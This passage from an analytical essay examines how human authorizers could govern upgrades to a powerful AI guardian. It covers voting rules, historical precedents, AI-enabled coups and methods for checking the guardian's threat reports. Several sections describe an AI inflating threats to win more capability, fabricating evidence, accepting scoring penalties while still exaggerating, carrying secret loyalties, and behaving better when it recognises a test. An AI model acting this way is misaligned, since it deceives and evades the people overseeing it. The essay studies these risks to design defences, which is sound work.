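| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26.3% | 10.1% | 18.8% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 67.2% | 10.0% | 50.1% |

The best rule depends on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. Each authorizer is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so each yes vote multiplies the odds that the upgrade is good by four, and each no vote divides them by four. If good and bad requests are equally common, a 3–2 vote in favour gives odds of 4 to 1 that the upgrade is good, a 4–1 vote gives 64 to 1, and a 5–0 vote gives 1,024 to 1. The authorizers should therefore require four votes if a wrongful approval is between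 4 and 64 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and all five if it is between 64 and 1,024 times as bad. If it is worse than that, they should refuse every request.

Approving a bad upgrade could put an uncontrollable machine in charge of the world, but wrongly refusing an upgrade could let a rival build such a machine. The ratio of the two harms may therefore not be large. If they are about equally bad, a simple majority is the better rule, even for a decision this serious.

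The last two columns of the table drop the assumption that authorizers err independently. All the authorizers read the same report, which misleads every one of them in 10 per cent of cases. In the other 90 per cent, each errs independently one time in nine, so each is still wrong 20 per cent of the time overall. Under a unanimity rule, they now approve 10 per cent of bad upgrades instead of 0.03 per cent, and a thousand authorizers would do no better, because they all vote the same way when the report is wrong. Two governments with separate sources would wrongly approve only 4 per cent, fewer than any number of authorizers who share a report.

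Giving even one authorizer a separate source of information makes a large difference. Suppose one of the five has its own information and still errs 20 per cent of the time. If the rule requires its consent as well as a majority, the rate of wrongful approval falls from 11 to about 3 per cent, but the rate of wrongful refusal rises to 28 per cent.

The calculation also assumes honest votes. If one of the five refuses every request regardless of merit, a unanimity rule blocks every upgrade. A three-of-five rule can still approve upgrades, but with independent judgements it refuses 18 per cent of good ones instead of 5.8 per cent.

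### The veto in 1946 and since

Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and the United States would give up its bombs once effective controls were in place. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Baruch thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which would leave too little time for a long debate. The plan drew on the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal report, which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

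The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty and keep the veto. In December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. By then the dispute was quite narrow. Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make decisions by majority vote, but insisted that punishing a great power required the consent of all five. The American plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and got no further.

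Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto deserved so much attention. Critics at the time, including Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that the Baruch Plan would almost certainly have failed anyway, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb and many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly. So the episode is weak evidence about which voting rule works best.

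The negotiations over the American plan are better evidence about power outside the voting rules. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States could have withdrawn after the survey without giving up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union also argued, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others. A state that hosted the guardian's computers would have a similar advantage, since it might be able to upgrade the guardian or switch it off regardless of the vote. States would get fairer terms if they agreed on the authorizers before anyone built a guardian.

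A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each still veto it. In June 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea within days of the North's invasion, but only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. A similar rule for upgrades could suspend a government's vote when the dangerous rival is its own project, which would address Baruch's worry about violators using a veto to protect themselves. But it would also let the guardian suspend an opponent's vote by naming that government in a threat report, so someone other than the guardian would have to make the accusation.

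### Weighted votes

International organisations have gradually moved away from unanimity, according to the *lit review of some international organisations*. Technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and commodity organisations adopted weighted votes after the First World War. Weighted votes can give a powerful state enough control to persuade it to join, while leaving the other states some influence. The best-developed proposal of this kind for AI is based on Intelsat, which eleven countries set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network.

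Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, estimated at first from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

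Intelsat's members built a working global system within five years, which the atomic negotiators failed to do. But a vote on an upgrade would have much higher stakes than a vote on a satellite contract, because the losing states would have to live under a stronger guardian. Weighting votes by use or investment would also give the most votes to the state with the most to gain. The 60-day rule is the part most worth copying, although it rewards those who want an upgrade for waiting.

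The 2026 proposal from Forethought adapts this model to AGI. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could win most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine proposed founders could block one. The proposal lists deployment and the values trained into the AI as major decisions, but not the training of a more capable system. A charter for a guardian would have to add such training to the list, because otherwise the United States alone could approve the training of each upgrade.

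Forethought also backs the votes with physical controls. The founding members would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. Leaders of every founding member would also have access to switches that shut down the computers. These controls are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, and they address the objection that a formal veto means nothing in a crisis. But if a guardian had such switches, a rival could turn it off by bribing or threatening just one of nine governments.

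### Power over everyone else

Whoever controls the upgrades could use the guardian to dominate everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that no test detects and that takes effect later. Insiders could also keep the strongest tools for hacking, persuasion and weapons design to themselves. The argument is about future systems, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup.

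The argument applies strongly to a guardian, which would already do the work of many soldiers and police officers. An upgrade would also be a good opportunity to add a secret loyalty, since everyone would expect the new version to behave differently. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing advanced AI among several parties and buying critical systems from independent suppliers. Neither remedy works well here, because a guardian is meant to have no equal. That leaves rules about its use, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared authority over upgrades.

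Sharing authority among several institutions makes it harder for one person to seize. Suppose a would-be dictator has a 10 per cent chance of capturing any one of five institutions, independently of the others. The chance of capturing at least three is about 0.9 per cent, and the chance of capturing all five is one in 100,000. The institutions would have to be in different countries for the risks to be independent, since a president who controls one agency can often control others.

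But requiring unanimity risks deadlock, because the same dictator has a 41 per cent chance of capturing at least one institution, which is enough to block every upgrade. An honest government could also exploit its veto by demanding trade concessions or territory in return for its consent, and it would demand more as the guardian's margin fell.

One partial remedy is to require four votes of five but allow a refused request to come back twice. If the reviews were independent, the authorizers would wrongly approve 2.0 per cent of bad upgrades and still refuse 1.8 per cent of good ones after three reviews. Both error rates are lower than those of a single simple-majority vote. But each review would need new evidence or new reviewers, because the same people reading the same file would tend to repeat their mistakes.

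Another option is to divide the work. A small group of governments with their own intelligence services, including the main rivals, could approve a range of caps in advance by a four-of-five vote. A technical agency could then release each step within that range by majority vote, much as Gromyko was willing to let inspectors act by majority vote. The governments could still deadlock over the next range, but they would have time to resolve it.

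## Can the authorizers trust the guardian's own threat reports?

A guardian with worldwide surveillance might be the only party that can see its rivals clearly. The authorizers would then have to rely largely on its threat report, and a more alarming report would make an upgrade more likely. In the running example, the guardian's capability is 100, and it may request an upgrade when the strongest rival reaches 56. If the rival is actually at 50 but the guardian reports 70, the authorizers will believe that the margin has already fallen below 1.5 and that they are late. Evidence on how far to trust such reports comes from economic models of biased advisers, episodes in American national security, and a few experiments on current AI systems.

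### Three ways for a report to be wrong

The guardian might overstate threats because it wants more capability. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents, draws on the instrumental convergence thesis, a broader version of Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. *AM-Bench* lists five aims that would help a capable agent whatever its final goals, including self-preservation, resources and better cognitive abilities, and counts a restriction on an agent's improvement as a threat to one of them. Refusing an upgrade would be such a restriction. The thesis is theoretical and doesn't predict how strongly any particular system would want more capability.

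A guardian with no such wish could still overstate threats because it takes its mission seriously. Suppose it considers underestimating a rival nine times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. If it has to give a single figure, it will then choose one that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of being high enough. If its middle estimate is 56, and it thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of 1.3 of that, it will report 78. This isn't exactly a lie, but authorizers who then add a safety allowance will count the same caution twice. They can avoid this by asking for low, middle and high estimates instead of one number.

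The guardian can misjudge a rival's level in either direction, but overestimates matter more when a high enough report allows it to request an upgrade. If the rival's true level is 50 and the guardian's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 27 per cent of its reports will show 56 or more, which is enough to allow a request. After an underestimate, the guardian just reports again the next month.

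The authorizers could look for signs of these causes in the guardian's record. Misjudgments should make some estimates too high and others too low, excessive caution should raise all of them, and a wish for capability should mainly raise those that affect the guardian's own cap. The authorizers could compare its estimates of the same rival when they are considering an inspection and when they are considering an upgrade. But a guardian that knew about this comparison could exaggerate equally in both cases.

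### What a biased adviser can credibly report

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not, and sends a message that nobody can check and that doesn't itself affect either side's payoff. Economists call this cheap talk. In the simplest version, covered in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024), the threat level *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The authorizers choose an upgrade of size *a* and want it to match the threat, so their loss is (*a* − *t*)². The guardian wants an upgrade that is larger than this by a fixed bias *b*, so its loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)².

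Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the authorizers believed every report, a guardian that saw a threat of 0.5 would report 0.6. Authorizers who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the guardian would report 0.7, and they would learn to subtract 0.2. Exact figures therefore can't stay credible, but the two rough messages "below 0.3" and "above 0.3" can. After the lower message, the authorizers choose an upgrade of 0.15, the middle of that range, and after the higher one they choose 0.65. A guardian that sees a threat of exactly 0.3 would like an upgrade of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers the smaller upgrade if the threat is below 0.3 and the larger one if the threat is above 0.3, so it is in its interest to send the true message.

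Three messages are impossible at this bias. The guardian is indifferent at each boundary only if each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *w* is tiny. In *Module 4* of a course on financial disclosure, Jiang (2025) derives the general rule that *N* messages can be credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Two messages therefore require a bias below 0.25. At or above that level, the report conveys no information, and the authorizers should choose 0.5 whatever it contains.

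Two rough messages reduce the authorizers' average loss substantially, from 1/12 (about 0.083) with no information to 0.031. The guardian's bias also hurts the guardian itself. Its average loss is 0.041 in this arrangement, but would be only 0.01 if it could bind itself to report exact figures honestly. A mildly biased guardian should therefore welcome checks on its reports.

Reports of a small threat are also more precise than reports of a large one. At a bias of 0.04, four messages can be credible. The lowest covers only threats below 0.01, while the highest covers everything above 0.51, so the authorizers learn from a grave warning only that the threat is in the upper half of the range. They can rely on a report that a rival is weak because the guardian is arguing against its own upgrade.

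The model assumes that the authorizers know the guardian's bias and that the guardian wants a smaller upgrade when the threat is smaller. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk conveys nothing if the guardian wants the upgrade regardless of the threat and the decision is yes or no.

### Scoring the guardian's forecasts

The authorizers could penalize lies by scoring each forecast with a proper scoring rule once they know the outcome. Such a rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports what it really believes. One version sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the guardian believes a rival has a 30 per cent chance of passing 100 within six months. If it reports 30 per cent, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If it reports 60 per cent, the expected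 penalty rises to 0.30. The increase always equals the square of the exaggeration, here 0.3², or 0.09.

This works well for weather forecasts, which don't change the weather. But a threat forecast is supposed to change what the authorizers do. If they approve the upgrade and the rival never passes 100, the forecast may have been wrong, or the upgrade may have deterred the rival. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that when a forecast completely determines the decision, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly the best policy, because nobody observes the results of the options not taken.

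Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, found scoring rules that keep forecasts honest if the decision-maker chooses partly at random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the part of the score that depends on the outcome must count for more when the chosen option was unlikely. If the authorizers approved one in 50 of the requests they meant to refuse, those cases would carry 50 times the usual weight. But they would have to approve some upgrades they thought unnecessary and refuse others they thought essential.

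Rewarding accuracy can also distort the advice. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which a bad option has a certain outcome and the best option has several equally likely ones. If the best option has two possible outcomes, a standard quadratic score gives the adviser only 1/2 for recommending it, but 1 for recommending the bad option. A guardian scored this way might favour an upgrade that would certainly defeat a rival rather than negotiations that could go either way.

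Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, for the recommended option, a sound rule can strictly reward only a good recommendation and an honest estimate of its value to the decision-maker. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision-maker's success. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds that a rule can add a bonus for accuracy if the best option beats the others by a known minimum, because a bonus smaller than this minimum won't change the recommendation. A company can give a consultant shares, but the equivalent for a guardian would be a stake in human welfare, and authorizers who knew how to make the guardian care about that would have much less need for a scoring rule.

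These results mostly concern an adviser who cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers one with a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor uses a weather forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that offsets this interest, so that an ordinary scoring rule works again. But to set this payment, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster would gain.

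This is a serious obstacle for a guardian. Suppose the authorizers approve an upgrade whenever the reported risk is at least 50 per cent, and the guardian believes it is 45 per cent. Reporting 50 per cent lowers its expected score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, so it will exaggerate if the upgrade is worth more to it than that. Heavier penalties would deter large lies but not small ones near the threshold. The authorizers could instead compensate the guardian for a refusal, but if the compensation were too low by 0.01, the guardian would gain by exaggerating whenever its true estimate was between 40 and 50 per cent. Nobody knows what a guardian would accept in place of an upgrade, or whether it would care about its score.

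### Scoring only the reports that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to stop a forecaster from improving its score by influencing its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, an AI that only answers questions and is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is a proper score and *I* is 1 if a random event hides the answer from people and 0 if it doesn't.

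In the example, the authorizers might ask in month two how capable the strongest rival will be six months later. The rival's capability is now 56 and doubles every year, so the guardian expects 79. A device outside the guardian's control randomly seals one in twenty reports before anyone reads them. Six months after a sealed report, an automatic system measures the rival and imposes a penalty equal to the square of the forecast's error. The authorizers read only the other reports, which aren't scored, so the guardian can't improve its score by frightening them. Forecasting 110 instead of 79 would add 31², or 961, to the expected penalty on a sealed report, or about 48 averaged over all reports.

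The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads the report, which is an advantage when it reports threats. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want predictions of future risks to be self-negating, since a good warning leads someone to prevent the harm. Ordinary scoring would penalise the guardian for such a warning because the predicted harm didn't happen. Scoring only sealed reports avoids this problem.

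Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the result. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. The authorizers therefore couldn't judge such an oracle by the accuracy of the reports they had read.

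The drawback is that the authorizers sometimes have to decide without a report. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer. With one report a month, they would also get a scored report only once every twenty months on average, although each report could answer many questions. Scoring also requires someone to find out the truth eventually, and if only the guardian can see a hidden rival, the score would depend on the guardian's own word.

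Armstrong and O'Rourke's design also switches the oracle off before anyone reads an answer. A guardian has to keep running while on duty, so a separate system would have to write the reports. Even then, the design only removes the incentive to manipulate readers for a better score. A system whose goal was the upgrade itself could exaggerate in every report and accept the penalty on one in twenty.

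Their other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a short list of safe answers, such as yes or no. In the biased-adviser model, only two messages can be credible at a bias of 0.1 anyway, so a limit of two would deprive the authorizers of little information and leave the guardian much less room to persuade them.

### Bombers, missiles and wiretaps

American estimates of Soviet weapons in the 1950s show what can happen when an organisation that stands to gain from a threat also helps to measure it. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet Union flew its new Bison heavy bombers past foreign observers and then, by most accounts, flew the same aircraft past again. American analysts inferred that mass production had begun, and official estimates soon allowed for up to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960. The actual number was fewer than 200. Photographs from U-2 spy planes,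 which began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, helped to end the belief in a "bomber gap".

Fears of a "missile gap" followed the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In June 1961 the official estimate was still that 50 to 100 launchers were in place. The Air Force, which would operate the bombers and many of the missiles that America built in response, put the number at about 120, while the Army and Navy thought it was far lower. In September, after studying photographs from new satellites, analysts lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Soviet Union probably had about four.

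The Air Force's interest explains only part of this. American analysts feared missing a threat because of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was deliberately exaggerating his country's strength. The U-2 had also photographed only a fraction of Soviet territory, so its failure to find missiles proved little. All three kinds of error were therefore present, and people argued about the estimates for years until satellite photographs settled the matter. But for much of the following decade, American forecasts of Soviet missile deployments were too low, so the authorizers shouldn't conclude that they can always discount a warning.

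The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a closer match for the authorizers' position. Government lawyers apply to it in secret for permission to monitor suspected spies and terrorists, and usually nobody argues the other side. Critics call the court a rubber stamp. From 1979 to 2012 it approved almost 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, or roughly 0.04 per cent.

The court's defenders reply that the government files only strong applications and that the judges' staff send weak drafts back. The evidence partly supports them. Over three months in 2013, the court found that 24.4 per cent of applications changed substantially because of its questions. In 2017, when the published statistics included such changes, the court received 1,614 applications, refused 26 completely and 50 in part, and modified another 391. It therefore refused or modified 29 per cent of applications,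 at least in part. Ordinary American courts also approve more than 99 per cent of wiretap applications, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that judges are deferential.

A better test is whether the judges notice false or missing facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general later examined the files behind 25 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported statements in every one, although the department judged nearly all of them immaterial. Judges who hear only one side can question what is in an application, but they can't easily discover what the applicant left out. The authorizers would face the same problem, so they should audit a sample of past threat reports instead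 of relying on their refusal rate for reassurance.

### Experiments on AI advisers

Recent experiments have put AI systems in the position of Crawford and Sobel's adviser. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1, a stated bias and the payoff rule, and asked each to send a message to a decision-maker. They used five levels of bias and collected 39,569 messages. Some instructions told the model to maximise its own payoff, while others stressed honesty. The table's measure of information runs from 0 (a useless message) to 1 (a message that fully reveals the number). The results exclude one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to follow the required format.

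| Bias | Most messages that can be credible | Information in theory | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed far more information than the theory allows because they typically reported the true number plus the bias, rather than exaggerating strategically. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A decision-maker who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

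This result is fairly encouraging, but it may not hold for a guardian. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models in the same experiment how many messages the theory allows, the more advanced reasoning models gave a correct strategic answer in 20 to 99 per cent of cases, while the less advanced models almost never did. So the reasoning models could answer strategically but didn't do so without the hint. A guardian would be more capable than any of these models and might not need one.

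The authorizers may also fail to correct for the bias. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives. Software that reads the reports can also make mistakes. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' original program misread messages that contained ranges. It found only two levels of report in GPT-5.5's messages when they described seven.

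None of this evidence tests threat inflation directly, and apparently no published experiment has. The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* were given an invented payoff and had nothing of their own to gain. A direct test would give an AI system a fixed file of evidence about a rival and ask it to estimate the rival's strength. Researchers would randomly vary whether a high estimate leads to an upgrade for that system, an upgrade for a different system, or no decision. If the system gave higher estimates only when its own upgrade was at stake, that would suggest it wanted more capability. If its estimates rose equally for either upgrade, caution would be the more likely cause. Errors that stayed the same in every condition would suggest misjudgment. Current systems could be tested this way, though a system that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

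Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses a related problem. It considers a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and recommends that developers then carefully examine whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

### Ways to check a report

Independent intelligence is the most obvious remedy, since it ended the belief in a missile gap. It also protects a group of authorizers from all making the same mistake. It can help even if it is less accurate than the guardian's. Suppose that one in five alarming situations is a real threat, and that the guardian warns of every real threat but also of half the false ones. After its warning, the chance of a real threat is 33 per cent. Suppose also that a human agency notices only 60 per cent of real threats and raises false alarms 10 per cent of the time, independently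 of the guardian. If the agency also reports a threat, the chance rises to 75 per cent, and if it finds nothing, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

The agency must have its own sensors, staff and budget. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers of its risk reports are a reasonable model for its independence. Those reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. An agency that got its data from the guardian would not meet an equivalent standard.

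Inspectors could also check some of the guardian's claims directly. If a threat report lists 40 dangerous sites and 10 of them are harmless, five sites chosen at random have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one harmless site, and ten have a 96 per cent chance. Such inspections catch invented threats, the kind of error to expect from a guardian seeking an upgrade. They would not reveal a rival the guardian had failed to report.

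The problem changes more fundamentally when the authorizers can check the guardian's evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender may withhold information but may not lie. In those models, the receiver can learn from the sender's silence. A guardian facing the gravest possible threat will prove it to get the largest upgrade. The authorizers can then infer that a silent guardian faces a less serious threat, so a guardian facing the next gravest threat will want to prove that too, and so on down the scale. If the authorizers refuse any upgrade without proof, a guardian that wants one has a strong reason to show what it knows.

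The argument assumes that the guardian can prove a real threat and can't forge evidence of a false one, but neither is certain. Proving a threat might reveal how the guardian got into a rival's computers, and a system this capable could probably fabricate photographs and activity logs. The evidence would have to come from instruments that the guardian can't alter. The authorizers should also get the complete records, because a selection of true facts can mislead, as it did in the applications to monitor Carter Page.

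The authorizers could also use a second AI with the opposite incentive, rewarded for showing that upgrades are unnecessary. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives some theoretical support. If two or more forecasters compete under a zero-sum score, a decision-maker can get around Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result and choose the best option. But this assumes that the forecasters care about their scores and don't cooperate. Two copies of one model would share blind spots and might collude. A weaker critic might miss the flaws in the guardian's case, and a critic that could see rivals as well as the guardian can would almost be a second guardian.

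Theoretical results are mixed on whether two biased advisers keep each other honest. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which the decision-maker punishes both advisers whenever they disagree. This makes honesty worthwhile, but it fails if either adviser sometimes makes an innocent mistake. Two advisers are more useful if the question has several parts and their biases concern different ones. For example, if one is biased about the size of an upgrade and the other about its type, the authorizers could ask each about the part on which it has no reason to mislead.

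The same idea can make a single guardian more useful. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who always wants a sale. The seller can't credibly claim that both are excellent, but can credibly report which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A guardian that always wants an upgrade could likewise rank two rivals honestly if it gains equally from either answer. The authorizers could then use their few inspectors on the higher-ranked rival. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, though, because even a slight preference for one answer could decide the report.

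Finally, the authorizers could rely less on the report by agreeing in advance to grant any request up to a ceiling. In the biased-adviser model, the best ceiling is 1 minus the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the guardian would ask for 0.1 more than the threat warrants, up to a limit of 0.9, and the authorizers' average loss would be 0.009, compared with 0.031 when they interpret its messages. Even at a bias of 0.25, where its reports are worthless, a ceiling of 0.75 would halve their loss. This further supports approving a range of caps in advance. But the calculation counts only the mismatch between the upgrade and the threat and leaves out the risk that the stronger guardian is itself unsafe, so the authorizers could sensibly make such a promise only for versions they had already examined.

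## What does urgency do to the decision?

Inspections, second opinions and sealed forecasts all take time, and a growing rival limits how much time the authorizers have. By the earlier formula, if the guardian requests an upgrade at a margin of *m* and the rival's capability doubles every *D* months, the rival catches up in *D* × log₂(*m*) months. A request at a margin of 1.5 leaves the authorizers seven months if *D* is 12, but less than eight weeks if *D* is 3. METR's faster estimate for AI agents, a doubling every 89 days, is close to the second case.

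These figures overstate the time available, because the guardian is no longer sure of winning once its margin falls below 1.5. Engineers also need time to build, test and activate the new version. If that takes three months, the authorizers have four months to decide when *D* is 12. When *D* is 3, they would have to approve the upgrade more than a month before it was requested. The authorizers may not know which case they are in, because *D* is an estimate.

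### Asking earlier

The obvious remedy is to allow requests at a higher margin, but a rival that sets off a request while still far behind may run out of money, chips or ideas before it catches up. To illustrate the trade-off with an invented figure, suppose that half of all rivals, whatever their level, stall before their next doubling. A rival that sets off a request at a margin of *m* then has a 1/*m* chance of ever catching up.

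| Trigger margin | Months left if *D* is 12 | Months left if *D* is 3 | Requests about rivals that never catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 33% |
| 2 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 67% |
| 4 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 75% |

To get six months against a fast rival, the authorizers would have to consider requests at a margin of 4. If they approved every request, three in four upgrades would prove unnecessary, and each would make the guardian harder to oversee.

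The authorizers can avoid some of this waste by using two triggers, one that starts a review and a later one that releases the upgrade. If *D* is 12, a review that starts at a margin of 2 can run for five months before the margin reaches 1.5. A quarter of the rivals would stall in that time, and reviewing those would take only staff time. With a fast rival the same gap lasts five weeks, so the method helps least when the authorizers have the least time.

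### What gets dropped

Haste can do harm even when everyone reasons well. Measures to slow the rival take time to work, so a short deadline rules them out and leaves the upgrade as the only option.

Urgency can also leave authorizers no time to wait for a human agency's independent findings, so they have to act on the guardian's warning alone. In the earlier example, such a warning meant only a one-in-three chance of a real threat. A guardian could create this situation itself by deliberately exaggerating the rival's speed.

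That leaves the guardian's own case for the upgrade. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, worries that people who no longer understand an AI's self-improvement might let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Psychologists have tested whether people defer to machines in this way and whether haste makes it worse.

### Experiments on deferring to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI system's estimates. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI's advice made them more accurate overall, but they also gave up correct estimates for its wrong ones, at a rate of about 7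 per cent. Time pressure made these mistakes larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's figure, but it did not make them more common. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The sample is small, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier findings on time pressure conflict. One study they cite found that people relied more on automation when short of time, and another found that they relied on it less.

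Military decisions are closer to the authorizers' problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier tasks, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18 and 8 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

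Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, far more often. The public did so in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust of AI, since they include people who were simply confident in their first answer. Still, whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues can't show that the protection came from training. Everyone worked under time pressure, so their experiment does not measure the effect of haste either.

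People can also reject good advice when lives depend on it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Motivation seems to matter a good deal to whether people correct an AI's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI's errors less often when a correction took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar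 to their real jobs.

This is mildly good news, because the authorizers would be experts with a great deal at stake. But a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A guardian that had been right for years would therefore be hardest to doubt the first time it was wrong. The authorizers could prepare by practising on old threat reports, some with errors added, and by writing down their own estimates before reading the guardian's. Writing down estimates first wouldn't remove the bias, since the pathologists had also made their own estimates first, but it would show how much the guardian had changed the authorizers' estimates.

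### Minutes to decide

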